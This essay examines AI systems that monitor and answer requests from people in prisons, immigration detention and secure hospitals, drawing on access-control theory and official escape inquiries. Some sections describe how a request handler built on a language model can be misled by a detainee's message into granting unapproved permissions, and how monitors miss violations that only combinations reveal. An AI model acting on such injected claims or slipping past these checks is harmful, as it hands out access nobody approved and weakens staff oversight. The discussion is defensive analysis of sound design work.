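# AI supervision of people in custody: small accommodations, escape risk and welfare

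## Custody, requests and the jobs given to AI

People in prisons, immigration detention centres and secure psychiatric hospitals have to ask for most things, such as a longer phone call, a second blanket, a change of job, a curtain, or a meal after sunset during Ramadan. Until recently, staff handled these requests, and sometimes forgot to answer them. Governments are now bringing AI into these places to search messages and to score how likely a prisoner is to become violent, and the rules in American immigration detention now let it answer some requests. Anyone who runs such a system has to look after people and keep them in custody, and these two aims conflict most often over small requests.

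Suppose a man in an immigration detention centre has a video call with his wife and daughter every Sunday. The screen hangs in the dayroom beside the television, so he can barely hear them. He asks to take the call in an empty interview room down the corridor.

This request concerns his welfare, meaning his health, safety, dignity and contact with others. The call may be the only time that week he sees his daughter, and he may want to talk about money or an illness without thirty men listening. The request also affects security, because an officer can see and partly hear him in the dayroom, but perhaps nobody can in the interview room. The walk there takes him past doors he doesn't normally pass, and the camera shows the room and its window to whoever is on the other end. He is almost certainly not planning anything, but official inquiries have found that a series of concessions about this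 size helped some escapes along, so a request can't be granted just because it is small.

An accommodation is a small departure from the standard regime that staff grant for comfort, health, religion, family contact or convenience. Staff have to weigh it against containment, which means keeping a person inside the place of custody and unable to harm people from there. A prisoner who phones a friend and gets him to threaten a witness has therefore breached containment, even without leaving his cell.

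A capability is something a confined person can do. A prisoner with a kitchen job, for example, can walk from his wing to the kitchen without an escort, and normally somebody decided to allow this. A capability leak is a capability that nobody decided to grant, and that arises from permissions staff gave for other reasons. Suppose a prisoner gets the job of pushing the laundry trolley between two wings because he needs work. Some weeks later, an officer lets him keep his own books on the trolley because his cell is damp. Together, the two permissions let him carry goods between wings, although no one considered whether he should be able to.

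This gets worse over time because many accommodations stay in force until someone withdraws them. For example, a patient who is given an extra half-hour in the garden during a bad week in March may still have it in June because nobody was responsible for ending it.

### Three kinds of custody

Prisons hold people sentenced by a criminal court and some who are still awaiting trial. How much harm an escape would do depends a great deal on who escapes. The prison service in England and Wales sorts men accordingly, from category A, for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous to the public, down to category D, for those it trusts in open prisons. Michigan has four levels for its general population, numbered I, II, IV and V (there is no III). According to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026), a prisoner's level affects how freely he moves, how closely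 staff supervise him and which activities he can join. A security level is in effect a set of permissions granted in advance, and many requests for an accommodation are requests for one permission that prisoners at a lower level already have.

Immigration detention is civil. The state holds people so that they attend their hearings and can be deported if they lose, not to punish them. Many have no criminal conviction. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had roughly 60,000 people in detention in June 2026, according to WGAU's *ICE says relaxed detention standards 'reduce the burden' on contractors* (2026), an Associated Press story. If the man with the video call walked out, the government would lose track of him and his case would stall. That would be a real failure of containment, but an escape by someone with no record of violence puts nobody in obvious danger.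 Some detainees do have serious convictions, which changes the assessment of risk.

Immigration detention can be hard to tell apart from criminal custody. Some ICE detainees are held in ordinary jails, and ICE says its latest standards move closer to those the U.S. Marshals Service uses for federal prisoners awaiting trial. If a vendor sells a detention centre a tool built for prisons, the tool may well treat an escape as seriously as a prison would.

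Secure psychiatric hospitals hold people under mental health law, because a disorder makes them a danger to others or to themselves and they need treatment in hospital. Some arrive through the courts or from prison, and the Ministry of Justice may place restrictions on them. Here English practice grades the harm of an escape more openly than anywhere else. In NHS England's *Adult Medium Secure Service Specification* (2018), high secure hospitals are for people who pose "a grave and immediate risk to the public", and escape from them must be impossible. Medium secure hospitals take people who present a serious risk of harm to others, and their escape "must be prevented". Low secure units take those whose risk is lower again. (In NHS England's *Adult Low Secure Service Specification* (2018), from the same month, the same sentences have "should" in place of "must", which is a reason not to lean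 too hard on the verbs.)

An escape from hospital can also hurt the patient, who may stop taking medication or attempt suicide. But a hospital has a stronger reason than a prison to let people do more. In Scotland, the Forensic Network's *Low Secure Referral Guidance* (2025) treats low secure care as a stage on the way to greater independence and life in the community. A patient there who is never allowed to do anything new isn't progressing towards discharge. An unescorted walk may be a treatment goal for that patient, even though it would be a security lapse in a category A prison.

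The consequences of granting the same request therefore depend on who makes it. Moving a call out of an officer's hearing could be a serious risk with a prisoner who runs a drug business, a trivial one with a detainee who has no record, and a benefit to a patient who is practising how to manage a difficult conversation alone. An AI system that applies one fixed notion of "escape risk" will misjudge at least one of these cases.

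### Walls, procedures and people

British secure hospitals divide security into three layers. Physical security is the fences, locks and personal alarms. Procedural security is the policies and routines, such as searches, counts, and rules about who may be where and when. Relational security is what staff know about the people they look after and the mood of the ward, and how they use that knowledge. These descriptions come from the Department of Health's *See Think Act* (2010), a handbook for everyone who works on a secure ward, including cleaners and caterers. The Royal College of Psychiatrists now offers a third edition on its website. Prisons use much the same scheme, though prison staff often call the relational layer "dynamic security".

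The Department of Health wants all three in place at all times, and says that one should "never substantially compensate for the absence or ineffectiveness of another". By that standard, better cameras should not be relied on to make up substantially for having fewer nurses.

An accommodation usually changes the procedural layer. Letting the detainee take his call in the interview room changes the rule about where calls happen and who can see them, but leaves the walls and locks as they were. Some accommodations also change the physical layer, such as a curtain that blocks a line of sight. To judge whether they can safely relax a procedure, staff need relational information, such as whether the detainee is calmer or more agitated after these calls, or whether he has started asking which officers work on Sundays.

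In one example from the handbook, the ward rule is that the common room television goes off at 10pm, but at 10pm the match has ten minutes left and everything is going fine. One contributor questions whether staff would really turn it off, and thinks doing so would only raise the tension over something that hardly matters. In another example, patients go to their rooms before ten, but staff might take a very distressed patient to the quiet room to talk.

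According to the Department, staff can give different answers and still be consistent if they reach their decisions in the same way. The team agrees which boundaries are non-negotiable, which are flexible, and which factors to consider when deciding on the flexible ones. The answer to a request can then change from one night to the next because something on the ward has changed. Staff should also explain to patients how they decide, so that a change doesn't look like favouritism.

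In the same few pages, the Department also warns about the opposite risk. When staff let a non-negotiable boundary go because it's easier at the time, patients are likely to push further, and the boundary is hard to restore. Sometimes a patient does this on purpose. Prison staff call it conditioning, meaning gradually getting staff used to being less vigilant. The Department describes it as someone using the power of their personality, repeatedly and over time, to change how another person acts or thinks, and lists escape and suicide among the possible results. The warning is based on the experience of people who work on secure wards, with no controlled study, so it's better evidence of what experienced staff watch for than of how often the harm occurs.

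Relational security is the hard layer for AI. Software can read the ten o'clock rule and the case notes, but it can't use information that nobody recorded. The handbook describes a patient whose team assumed he was happy about moving to a less secure unit, but he was growing more and more scared. He absconded, meaning he left without having to break through a physical barrier. His notes would probably have shown good progress. When someone brings a request to an officer, the officer also learns a little about how that person is doing. If a tablet takes the request instead, that chance to learn is lost. This follows fairly directly from what relational security is, though it isn't a measured effect.

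### How much authority the software has

Two sorts of software matter here. A monitoring system analyses calls, messages, video or sensor data and raises flags, a flag being an alert that asks a member of staff to look at something. A request handler receives, sorts, answers or decides the requests of confined people. But the label on the product tells you less than the authority that comes with it, and there are four levels of that. With the Sunday video call, they look like this:

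- A system that flags picks out a remark in the call about a delivery gate, and asks an officer to listen.
- A system that recommends looks at the request and the man's record and proposes "yes, with the door open". An officer makes the decision.
- A system that decides sends him the yes or no itself, and that is the answer unless somebody steps in.
- A system that acts also carries the answer out: it books the room, extends the call, releases the door.

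In late 2026, AI systems that flag and systems that recommend are in use in custody. Systems that decide are rare, and the clearest example does not involve accommodations. Systems that act on a confined person's request have only been proposed.

In England, an AI language-analysis tool goes through messages on phones seized from prisoners and flags those that may point to violence, smuggling or plans to escape, for staff to follow up. According to the Ministry of Justice's July 2025 press release *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, the tool has analysed more than 8.6 million messages from 33,000 phones. American prisons and jails also buy commercial products that monitor calls.

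The Ministry of Justice's violence predictor uses factors such as a prisoner's age and past violent incidents in custody to help officers decide whom to supervise more tightly or move. The ministry's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) sets out the principle that AI should "support, not substitute, human judgment".

Michigan is harder to classify. Its corrections department planned to start piloting a new tool for assigning security levels at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The department expects the tool's predictions of violence to be about 30 percent more accurate, but doesn't explain how it got the figure. It doesn't call the tool AI, although Recidiviz, the nonprofit that supplied the technology, says its wider platform uses AI. Cartwright points out that the department's announcement also leaves open whether staff can override the result. That determines whether the tool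 recommends a security level or sets it, though the code could be identical in both cases.

In Louisiana, a risk score put a 70-year-old blind man who uses a wheelchair at moderate risk of reoffending, and he automatically lost his eligibility for parole. He had no disciplinary violations. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA retells the case, found by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, in *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026). The software only produced the score, and a rule written by people turned it into a decision.

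AI has come closest to deciding everyday requests in American immigration detention. In June 2026 ICE issued revised detention standards, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE published revised national detention standards that strip employment rights of detainees* (2026) lists as final. The standards let facilities use machine translation or generative AI for "noncritical communication" and informal interactions. Common Dreams' *ICE’s New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous*, an opinion piece hostile to the change, quotes wording that permits using these tools for "reviewing and responding to" a detainee's non-English grievance "or other request" about basic issues in detention. A request for a quieter room would seem to fit that description. The standards permit this use but don't prove that any facility has handed its requests to a chatbot.

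Under the 2025 version, ICE required interpretation and translation in all aspects of detention, from intake to disciplinary proceedings. The agency maintains that contractors must still provide these services free of charge. Homer Venters, an expert on correctional health care who spoke to the Associated Press, fears that detainees will lose access to human interpreters. His sharper objection is that grievances often contain urgent information, such as that a patient isn't getting lifesaving care. That objection looks right, and it applies beyond ICE, because someone has to read a message to know that it's noncritical. If software does that reading, even just to sort requests, it makes the most important decision, which is whether a human sees the message that day.

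Translation on its own is hard to place on the scale because it neither flags nor decides anything, but a bad translation can still turn a plea for a doctor into a complaint about the food. England is also piloting AI-assisted interpretation for prison conversations that don't concern legal matters.

Most of the systems that agencies have proposed but not yet deployed would be used to listen to or watch people. ICE wants a suite that would combine voice recognition, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detainees did (Kimery, 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). It would build voice profiles from archived calls, including profiles of relatives who answered the phone. So far ICE has only asked vendors for information, in a request that closed on 29 October 2026. It had not yet specified how long it would keep the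 profiles when Manríquez (2026) reported on the plan in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*. A Texas county is considering AI cameras for its jail (ABC News, 2026, *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response*). A proposal in Russia would have the prison service use algorithms to look for signs of aggression in prisoners' conversations (Радио Свобода, *Во ФСИН предложили использовать ИИ для анализа разговоров заключённых*).

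Simple automation has carried out a few actions in prisons for years, such as cutting off a phone call when the time runs out. An AI agent that weighs a man's request and then opens the interview room for him would go well beyond that. The Ministry of Justice plans to use agents, meaning AI that carries out several steps by itself, across the justice system. It intends to start with low-risk tasks in a sealed-off test environment, using made-up data, and the jobs it has in mind are filling in forms, cross-checking records and scheduling.

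## Theory: how separately harmless permissions combine

The prisoner with the laundry trolley could carry goods between wings, although nobody had decided to let him. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in computer programs since the 1970s. They defined "leak" precisely and proved that some checks on permissions can't work in general while others can.

### Lampson's confinement problem

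*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program owned by somebody else and wants it to do its job without passing the data to its owner. Lampson listed ways the data could still get out. The program could save a file where its owner would find it, or send the owner a message. It could encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that a second program could read the pattern from the slowdown. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because it has a proper purpose, and the slowdown a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

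If the program keeps no memory between jobs, forbidding it to call any other program is enough to stop all this. Lampson called this rule total isolation and rejected it as impractical. He proposed instead that any untrusted program called by a confined one must also be confined, and that a trusted supervisor must block the remaining channels. He doubted that anyone could list those channels rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity. He added that if a customer could accept some leakage, limiting it might take fewer resources than preventing it.

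A prison could isolate a man almost completely by holding him alone without calls, letters, visits or work. That would do him serious harm, and he has a right to see his lawyer. Once he has a lawyer, a doctor and a job, he has several legitimate channels to other people, and the prison has to decide how much leakage it can accept.

### The access matrix and the leak theorem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In one of their examples, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets another program, Joe, run Code and read Data. Sam's cells for both files then contain "own", Joe's cell for Code contains "execute", and Joe's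 cell for Data contains "read".

Commands change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out simple operations, such as entering or deleting a right, or creating a new subject.

Each cell P[s, o] of the matrix P holds the set of rights that subject s has over object o. A command leaks a right r if it adds r to a cell that does not already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for r if some sequence of permitted commands ends in a leak of r.

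By this definition Sam's gift to Joe is a leak, and Harrison and colleagues point out that leaks aren't necessarily bad, since any interesting system has them. To find the worrying ones, you remove the subjects you trust, such as an owner who could give a right away but won't, and then check whether the right can still spread. In custody, the term "capability leak" is narrower and covers only what nobody decided to grant.

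Their main result is that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every matrix and set of commands whether a right will leak. To prove this, they built a set of permissions that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, and the square's symbol becomes a right the subject has over itself. The commands change the rights exactly as the machine would change its tape, and one particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no procedure can predict every leak.

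Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in two other arguments in the 1976 paper, but the undecidability result stands. They also suggest a more natural definition of a leak, in which a right appears in an access-matrix cell that lacked it at the start. If a detainee gets his Sunday call back after a week's suspension, that is a leak under the 1976 definition but not under theirs.

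The proof depends on a system that can keep creating new subjects forever, but a prison has a limited number of people, rooms and telephones. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question can always be answered if no new subjects or objects can be created, though no known method stays fast as the system grows. Because of the theorem, no vendor can sell a checker that works on every possible set of rules, but a particular prison's rules may still be easy to check.

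Rules that depend on two permissions at once cause much of the difficulty. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop describes a later result for systems in which rights only accumulate. A procedure can decide whether a right will leak if each command tests for a single right, but the question is undecidable again if commands may test for two. "Anyone with a kitchen job may use the back corridor" is the easier kind of rule because it tests for one permission. Requiring an evening pass as well would make it the harder kind.

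The limits also apply to AI agents built on language models. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show that no procedure can predict in general whether an agent will run something equivalent to a known dangerous program. They also show that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. A detention centre that bought one certified agent for room bookings and another for calls would still have to examine the two together.

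### Systems simple enough to check

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, avoided the problem by allowing fewer kinds of command. Their take-grant model is a diagram of points joined by arrows labelled with rights, and only four rules can change it. A subject with a "take" right over another point can acquire any right that point has. A subject with a "grant" right over another point can give that point any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new points and give up rights.

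Rights can therefore travel only along take and grant arrows. A computer can check whether someone could acquire a right by looking for a suitable chain of arrows between him and a point that already has it. Creating new points doesn't connect him to a separate part of the diagram, because a new point is joined only to its creator. So the time this check takes grows only in proportion to the size of the diagram.

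Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, also showed how to calculate the smallest number of subjects who must act before a right can move. He calls their cooperation conspiracy, though someone who has the right may be tricked into helping. The number would be useful to a security manager, since a leak that needs one person's help is more urgent than one that needs six.

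An AI supervisor has to trace information as well as permissions. Bishop gives the example of a user who sees a document he has no authority to read. The user now has the information, but his rights haven't changed. Bishop therefore adds separate rules for tracking information. In custody, even a perfect list of permissions would leave out what a detainee has overheard.

Take-grant is too simple for a prison, where permissions come with times, places and limits. Other restricted systems come closer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), for example, describes rules that software can check, including quotas, caps for each recipient and a ban on sending anything after permission ends. A rule allowing three calls a week to approved numbers, and none once the approval lapses, would roughly fit. The Department of Health's ward television example would not fit, because staff decide at ten o'clock whether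 to let the match finish. A prison that wants reliable automatic checks has to write some of its rules more rigidly, and it should choose those rules carefully.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use. To let it save them, Tymshare allowed it to write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. He wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

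Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. It has authority of its own, and someone without that authority induces the program to use it on his behalf. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have helped much, because someone would have had to update it for every new sensitive file, and some people had good reason to write in that directory.

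His remedy is to make the customer hand over a kind of key, which both identifies a file and carries the authority to write in it. The compiler uses the customer's key for the customer's notes and its own key for its statistics. A customer without a key to the billing file has nothing to hand over. (Hardy calls these keys "capabilities", a more technical use of the word than the one for things a confined person can do.)

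A request handler that can act on requests is also a deputy. For example, it might be able to book rooms and extend calls, while a detainee can only ask. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the danger in terms of the matrix: the user's row lacks a right that the agent's row has, and the agent uses that right to carry out the user's request.

This can happen without dishonesty. A detainee writes, "The nurse said I should have the quiet room in the afternoons." The nurse meant it as a suggestion and planned to ask a doctor. If the handler treats the sentence as an order from healthcare and books the room, the detainee has a permission that no clinician approved.

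Language models are especially prone to this. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them inherently confusable in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A model receives its operator's instructions and the detainee's message as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them, so he expects designers can reduce the risk but perhaps never remove it. He recommends that while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has.

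Under this rule, a detainee can't book a room, so a model reading his message shouldn't be able to either. The model could sort the message and suggest an answer, and ordinary software would check for the clinician's own entry before booking anything. An officer who reads only the model's summary could still be misled, so he needs to see the original message too.

Human deputies get confused too. For example, an officer may unlock a door because a prisoner tells him the governor has agreed. The officer can at least phone the governor to check, and a handler needs an equivalent way to verify such claims.

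### Three offices and one tablet

In an invented example, a man in an immigration detention centre makes three requests. Each goes to a different office, so nobody notices how they combine.

In March, the education office lends him a tablet for an English course with live video lessons from an outside tutor. The office requires lessons to take place in the classroom, where an officer sits, and they do. In April, healthcare lets him spend his afternoons alone in a quiet room because he has migraines, after checking that he has a clinical need and is at no risk of harming himself. In May, he wants to do his homework outside the classroom, and the residential office lets him carry his course materials, including the tablet, after checking that everything is on the list of approved items.

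The matrix now looks like this:

| | Tablet | Classroom | Quiet room |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detainee** | call (March), carry (May) | enter | enter alone (April) |
| **Tutor** | call | | |
| **Officer** | | watch | |

Each office applied its own rule correctly, and all three requests were approved. A check of the combined permissions would instead test whether the detainee can take a device that reaches an outsider into a room that no officer watches. He can't do this in the classroom, but he can in the quiet room, so he now has unobserved contact with someone outside, which none of the offices decided to give him.

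Checking the permissions in pairs would also have missed this, because any two are harmless without the third. If he can't carry the tablet, it stays in the classroom. If he can't use the quiet room, he has to stay in the room an officer is watching. If the tablet can't make calls, he can only do his homework in the quiet room.

Blaming whoever made the last decision, in this case the residential office, is often a mistake, as Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compositional Policy Violations*. In one of their examples, an insurer's automated process merges duplicate warnings and reclassifies others, until too few remain to send the case to a senior reviewer. Whichever step runs second takes the count below the threshold, so the order of the steps determines which one appears to be at fault. Similarly, if the man's migraines had started in June, healthcare would have made the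 last decision and appeared to be at fault.

The combination can arise even when nobody requests anything. Suppose the manager moves the classroom officer to another post. That removes "watch" from the matrix, and the March permission alone now gives the man unobserved contact. A check that runs only when someone makes a request will miss this, so the centre would need to keep a shared record of permissions and check it again whenever staffing or rooms change.

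Unobserved contact may be harmless. The man may want to ask his tutor about irregular verbs, and detainees should be able to talk to their lawyers in private. So when the check finds a combination, someone still has to decide whether it matters and what to change. Looking at the whole state helps with that decision too. The residential office could only have refused the homework, but someone who sees all three permissions can leave them in place and make the tablet's calls work only in the classroom. That restriction would barely affect the man, whereas losing the quiet room would leave him in pain.

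People seem to judge better when they can see more than the latest request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. In one case, the user had said an auditor could receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file built from the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55 percent of the forbidden requests. Those who also saw the user's original rule and a full log approved 32.5 percent. A third version contained the same facts as the log but also stated the combined effect in one sentence. Approvals with that version were 24.2 percent, though the difference from the plain log could be due to chance.

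People approved 7 of the 30 forbidden requests that depended on a link across several steps, whether they saw the log or the summary. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7 percent with the shortest prompt to 85.8 percent with the summary. Half the requests in the experiment were forbidden, but nearly all requests in custody are harmless. The same fall there would mean about 58 extra refusals per 1,000 harmless requests.

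For some rules, even the full record of one case isn't enough to detect a violation. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times affect what it offers. Any single offer looks innocent. They prove that a monitor that sees one case at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations of this kind. When they tested language models one step at a time, the models missed nearly all of them. A centre that forbids its request handler to use medical notes when allocating visits would have the same problem. It would have to compare cases that differ only in the notes to find out whether the notes made a difference.

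### Counting the combinations

One person's twenty standing permissions make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 triples. An officer who spent a minute on each combination would need about 22 hours. A twenty-first permission would add another 20 pairs and 190 triples. Permissions also combine between people. Sixty detainees with twenty permissions each have 1,200 in total, which make 719,400 pairs.

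Software can avoid most of this work by searching for a forbidden outcome, as in the question about the tablet. With thirty rooms and ten devices, there are only 300 cases to check. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) describes a similar shortcut in network security, which finds routes by which data could pass improperly through a chain of individually approved computers. But these searches only work for outcomes that somebody has thought to list, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list them all.

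Small risks also add up. Suppose a prison makes 500 grants, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of contributing to a breach of containment. The chance that at least one contributes is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. The 0.1 percent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance per grant is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one contribution is about 5 percent, and if it is 1 percent, over 99 percent. At 0.1 percent, the prison would still have to refuse 1,000 requests, on average, to prevent one contribution to a breach.

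Real grants aren't independent, so the true risk could be higher or lower than 39 percent. It is higher if permissions make each other more dangerous. Suppose 100 of the 500 grants go to people who already have several, and each of those carries a 0.5 percent risk because it has more permissions to combine with. The total risk would then be about 59 percent. Someone who collects permissions on purpose would raise it further.

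The risk is lower if several grants contribute to the same breach. Suppose the 500 grants come in 100 bundles of five, and in each bundle either all five contribute or none does. Each grant still has a 0.1 percent chance of contributing to a breach, but the chance of any breach falls to about 10 percent. Staff may also review everyone's permissions after a near miss. Some accommodations probably reduce the danger themselves, since a man who can speak to his daughter every Sunday has one less reason to escape.

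### Where people differ from programs

Security engineers give each program as few rights as it needs, and they lose little by being strict because denying a program a permission doesn't hurt it. Denying a detainee a permission, however, may leave his migraine untreated or prevent him from ever seeing his child. A prison that granted no permissions would be the safest by the theory's measure, but it would be cruel and unlawful. An access matrix helps staff find combinations of permissions, but they need other grounds for deciding which ones to allow.

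Under these models, a right also counts as unsafe if it could spread, however unlikely that is. This makes sense for software, because an attacker's program can try thousands of sequences in a few seconds. Most people in custody never try this, and those who do have to spend weeks among staff who know them. An officer may notice that the man with the tablet comes out of the quiet room looking frightened, which matters for his welfare and perhaps for security, but the matrix has no way to record it.

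Staff can also gradually become less reliable through conditioning, which figured in the inquiry into the 1994 escape from Whitemoor prison. Harrison and colleagues remove trusted subjects before they test for leaks, and in a prison that would mean leaving out the officers, even though their reliability can change. The matrix would still contain the word "watch" even if the classroom officer had stopped looking up.

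Staff can withdraw permissions, and this helps them more than the theory suggests. The models include deletion, but a system counts as unsafe if any possible sequence ends in a leak. Being able to delete a right on Friday doesn't make the system safe if the leak could happen on Thursday. In practice, a review after two weeks may well come before anything goes wrong. But withdrawing a permission can't undo what the man has already told someone, and he may take the loss of a permission he relied on as a punishment.

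*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that checking permissions at the start of a long task isn't enough, and that if someone withdraws a permission partway through, the change must interrupt the agents. For example, if a request handler has booked the quiet room for six weeks and healthcare ends the permission in the second week, the remaining bookings must be cancelled.

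## What escape inquiries found about small concessions

In theory, permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. The best evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from official inquiries. After a serious escape or scandal, a government usually appoints a senior outsider to interview staff, read the records and reconstruct what happened. Five investigations in the United Kingdom and the United States, published between 1984 and 2016, describe small concessions in enough detail to compare. The investigators don't always blame the concessions, and the earliest investigation cleared several of them.

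### Orderlies and civilian clothes at the Maze

On 25 September 1983, 38 prisoners took over their block at the Maze, a maximum-security prison in Northern Ireland, and headed for the gate. Thirty-five got past the perimeter, and 19 were still free when the inquiry reported. An officer, James Ferris, died after a prisoner stabbed him.

Sir James Hennessy, the Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales, arrived the next morning. His team worked from an office inside the prison for four and a half weeks, interviewing 115 current and former staff and every escaper who was back in custody (Hennessy, 1984, *Report of an Inquiry into the security arrangements at HM Prison, Maze*). He promised the staff that nobody would use their statements to discipline them, which probably made them franker. He tried to judge each decision by what people knew when they made it.

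The block, H7, held 125 prisoners, all from the Provisional IRA. Twenty-four worked as orderlies, cleaning and doing other jobs around the block, and staff gave them a lot of freedom to move about. Five orderlies began the takeover from the places where they normally worked. Two of them started with small requests that staff might have granted on any other Sunday. One asked a senior officer if they could discuss a personal problem in private, and the other asked an officer to let him into the entrance lobby to sweep it. Both officers agreed.

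Each orderly had a reason to be where he was. But nobody had decided to let five members of the same organisation stand close to the staff who could raise the alarm, so this was a capability leak.

Hennessy thought the prison's physical security was good, with two exceptions, so the prisoners had to wear down the staff instead. He concluded that they did this through a deliberate policy of conditioning. H7 got a reputation as a "liberal" block, and many of its officers became complacent. He called it a serious error of judgement to give orderly jobs to three of the men who later led the takeover. The Governor had also created extra orderly posts without consulting headquarters. Hennessy wanted a board to approve each orderly after hearing from security staff. He also advised against bringing back the gate lodge orderly job, since a prisoner working there could learn about the main gate.

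Hennessy also examined the concessions that many officers resented most. The government had let prisoners wear their own clothes and had changed the rules on matters such as parcels, visits and time spent together. He found that civilian clothing did not contribute "significantly, if at all" to the success of the escape. The other changes had no significant effect on security either, and didn't make the escape easier. But the failure to increase precautions to match the concessions did weaken the prison's general security.

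Proper searches after visits were one of the missing precautions. Hennessy believed that for several months before the escape, staff had not used a metal detector to search prisoners after visits. A prison can allow more visits and still search prisoners properly afterwards, but the Maze had only allowed more visits.

The concessions may also have done some harm indirectly. Many officers saw them as giving in to terrorists, and some seemed to think this justified a hands-off attitude to the prisoners. If so, staff's reaction to the decision about clothes did more harm than the clothes themselves, and managers could have reduced that harm by explaining the decision better and insisting on the remaining rules.

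Hennessy was reporting to a minister in the government that had made these changes, which is a reason for some caution. But he criticised that minister's department for giving too little priority to known weaknesses at the main gate, so he doesn't seem to have been protecting it.

Some of the failures were unrelated to concessions. Officers at two internal gates let the kitchen lorry through unchecked with the escapers in the back. The officer at the first gate did so after recognising the driver. Hennessy called both officers negligent.

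### How curtains became normal at Whitemoor

The Home Secretary told Parliament that he was sending Hennessy's report to the governors of all closed prisons in England and Wales (Hansard, 1984). Many of the same things went wrong in Cambridgeshire ten years later.

On 9 September 1994, five IRA members and an armed robber escaped from the Special Secure Unit at Whitemoor, a small prison within the prison that staff believed to be escape-proof. They shot and wounded an officer. Police and prison staff caught all six the same night.

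Sir John Woodcock, a former Chief Inspector of Constabulary, led the inquiry and published his *Report of the enquiry into the escape of six prisoners* in December 1994. His team interviewed more than a hundred people, from prison officers to former ministers, according to a review in the London Review of Books. All six escapers declined to talk to him. He couldn't name the people he criticised because a criminal investigation was still under way.

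The concessions he listed were mostly about comfort and privacy. A prisoner complained about the lack of privacy in the hobbies room, which had no camera. Staff let prisoners cover the window with a sheet, and net curtains eventually replaced it. The television room had Venetian blinds, and a large refrigerator blocked the windows of the gym. Officers could no longer see properly into any of these rooms.

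To keep up morale, staff and relatives brought in takeaway meals, and officers drove up to 25 miles to collect food orders. Packages therefore flowed steadily into a unit whose X-ray equipment didn't work properly. Prisoners also kept so many belongings, in one case at least 300 items in 23 boxes, that staff stopped completing the searches.

The concession on searches began with a single complaint, from a woman who visited the unit, about the rub-down search, in which an officer runs their hands over a visitor's clothes. In 1992 the prison suspended compulsory rub-down searches, and visitors became merely "liable" to one. Officials and a minister then passed the question back and forth for 17 months. Woodcock thought the guns might have come in during this time, but he never found out how they arrived. Mills (1994) reports in *IRA escape a `disaster waiting to happen'* that Woodcock thought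 the lack of searching was bad enough, but that the message it gave staff, that security didn't matter, was possibly worse.

Woodcock identified two beliefs behind these concessions. Staff thought nobody could escape from the unit, and they feared a riot like the one at Strangeways prison in Manchester in 1990. An officer who holds both beliefs sees no danger in agreeing to a request for a curtain and a great deal in refusing, so even a conscientious officer will agree nearly every time.

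Officers also had reason to fear for themselves. The IRA had attacked prison staff at their homes in Northern Ireland, so these prisoners didn't have to make explicit threats. Woodcock concluded that intimidation and weak leadership had conditioned the staff.

That explains why one officer gives way, but a curtain stays up only if every officer gives way. *The Billy Wright Inquiry* (MacLean, Coyle and Oliver, 2010), which examined the murder of a loyalist prisoner at the Maze in 1997, describes how this happens. It says conditioning can be an organised campaign or a series of uncoordinated events.

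Their example is a television room in an English prison where prisoners cover the windows and shut the door. A strong-willed officer takes the covers down and gets severe abuse for it. A weaker officer tells the prisoners to remove them, and does nothing when they don't. Fairly soon the strong-willed officers stop bothering, because they feel their colleagues aren't supporting them. The covers are now allowed in practice, although no one ever approved them. The panel knew about Whitemoor when they wrote this, so the example doesn't independently confirm what happened there, but it does show the steps by which a concession can become established.

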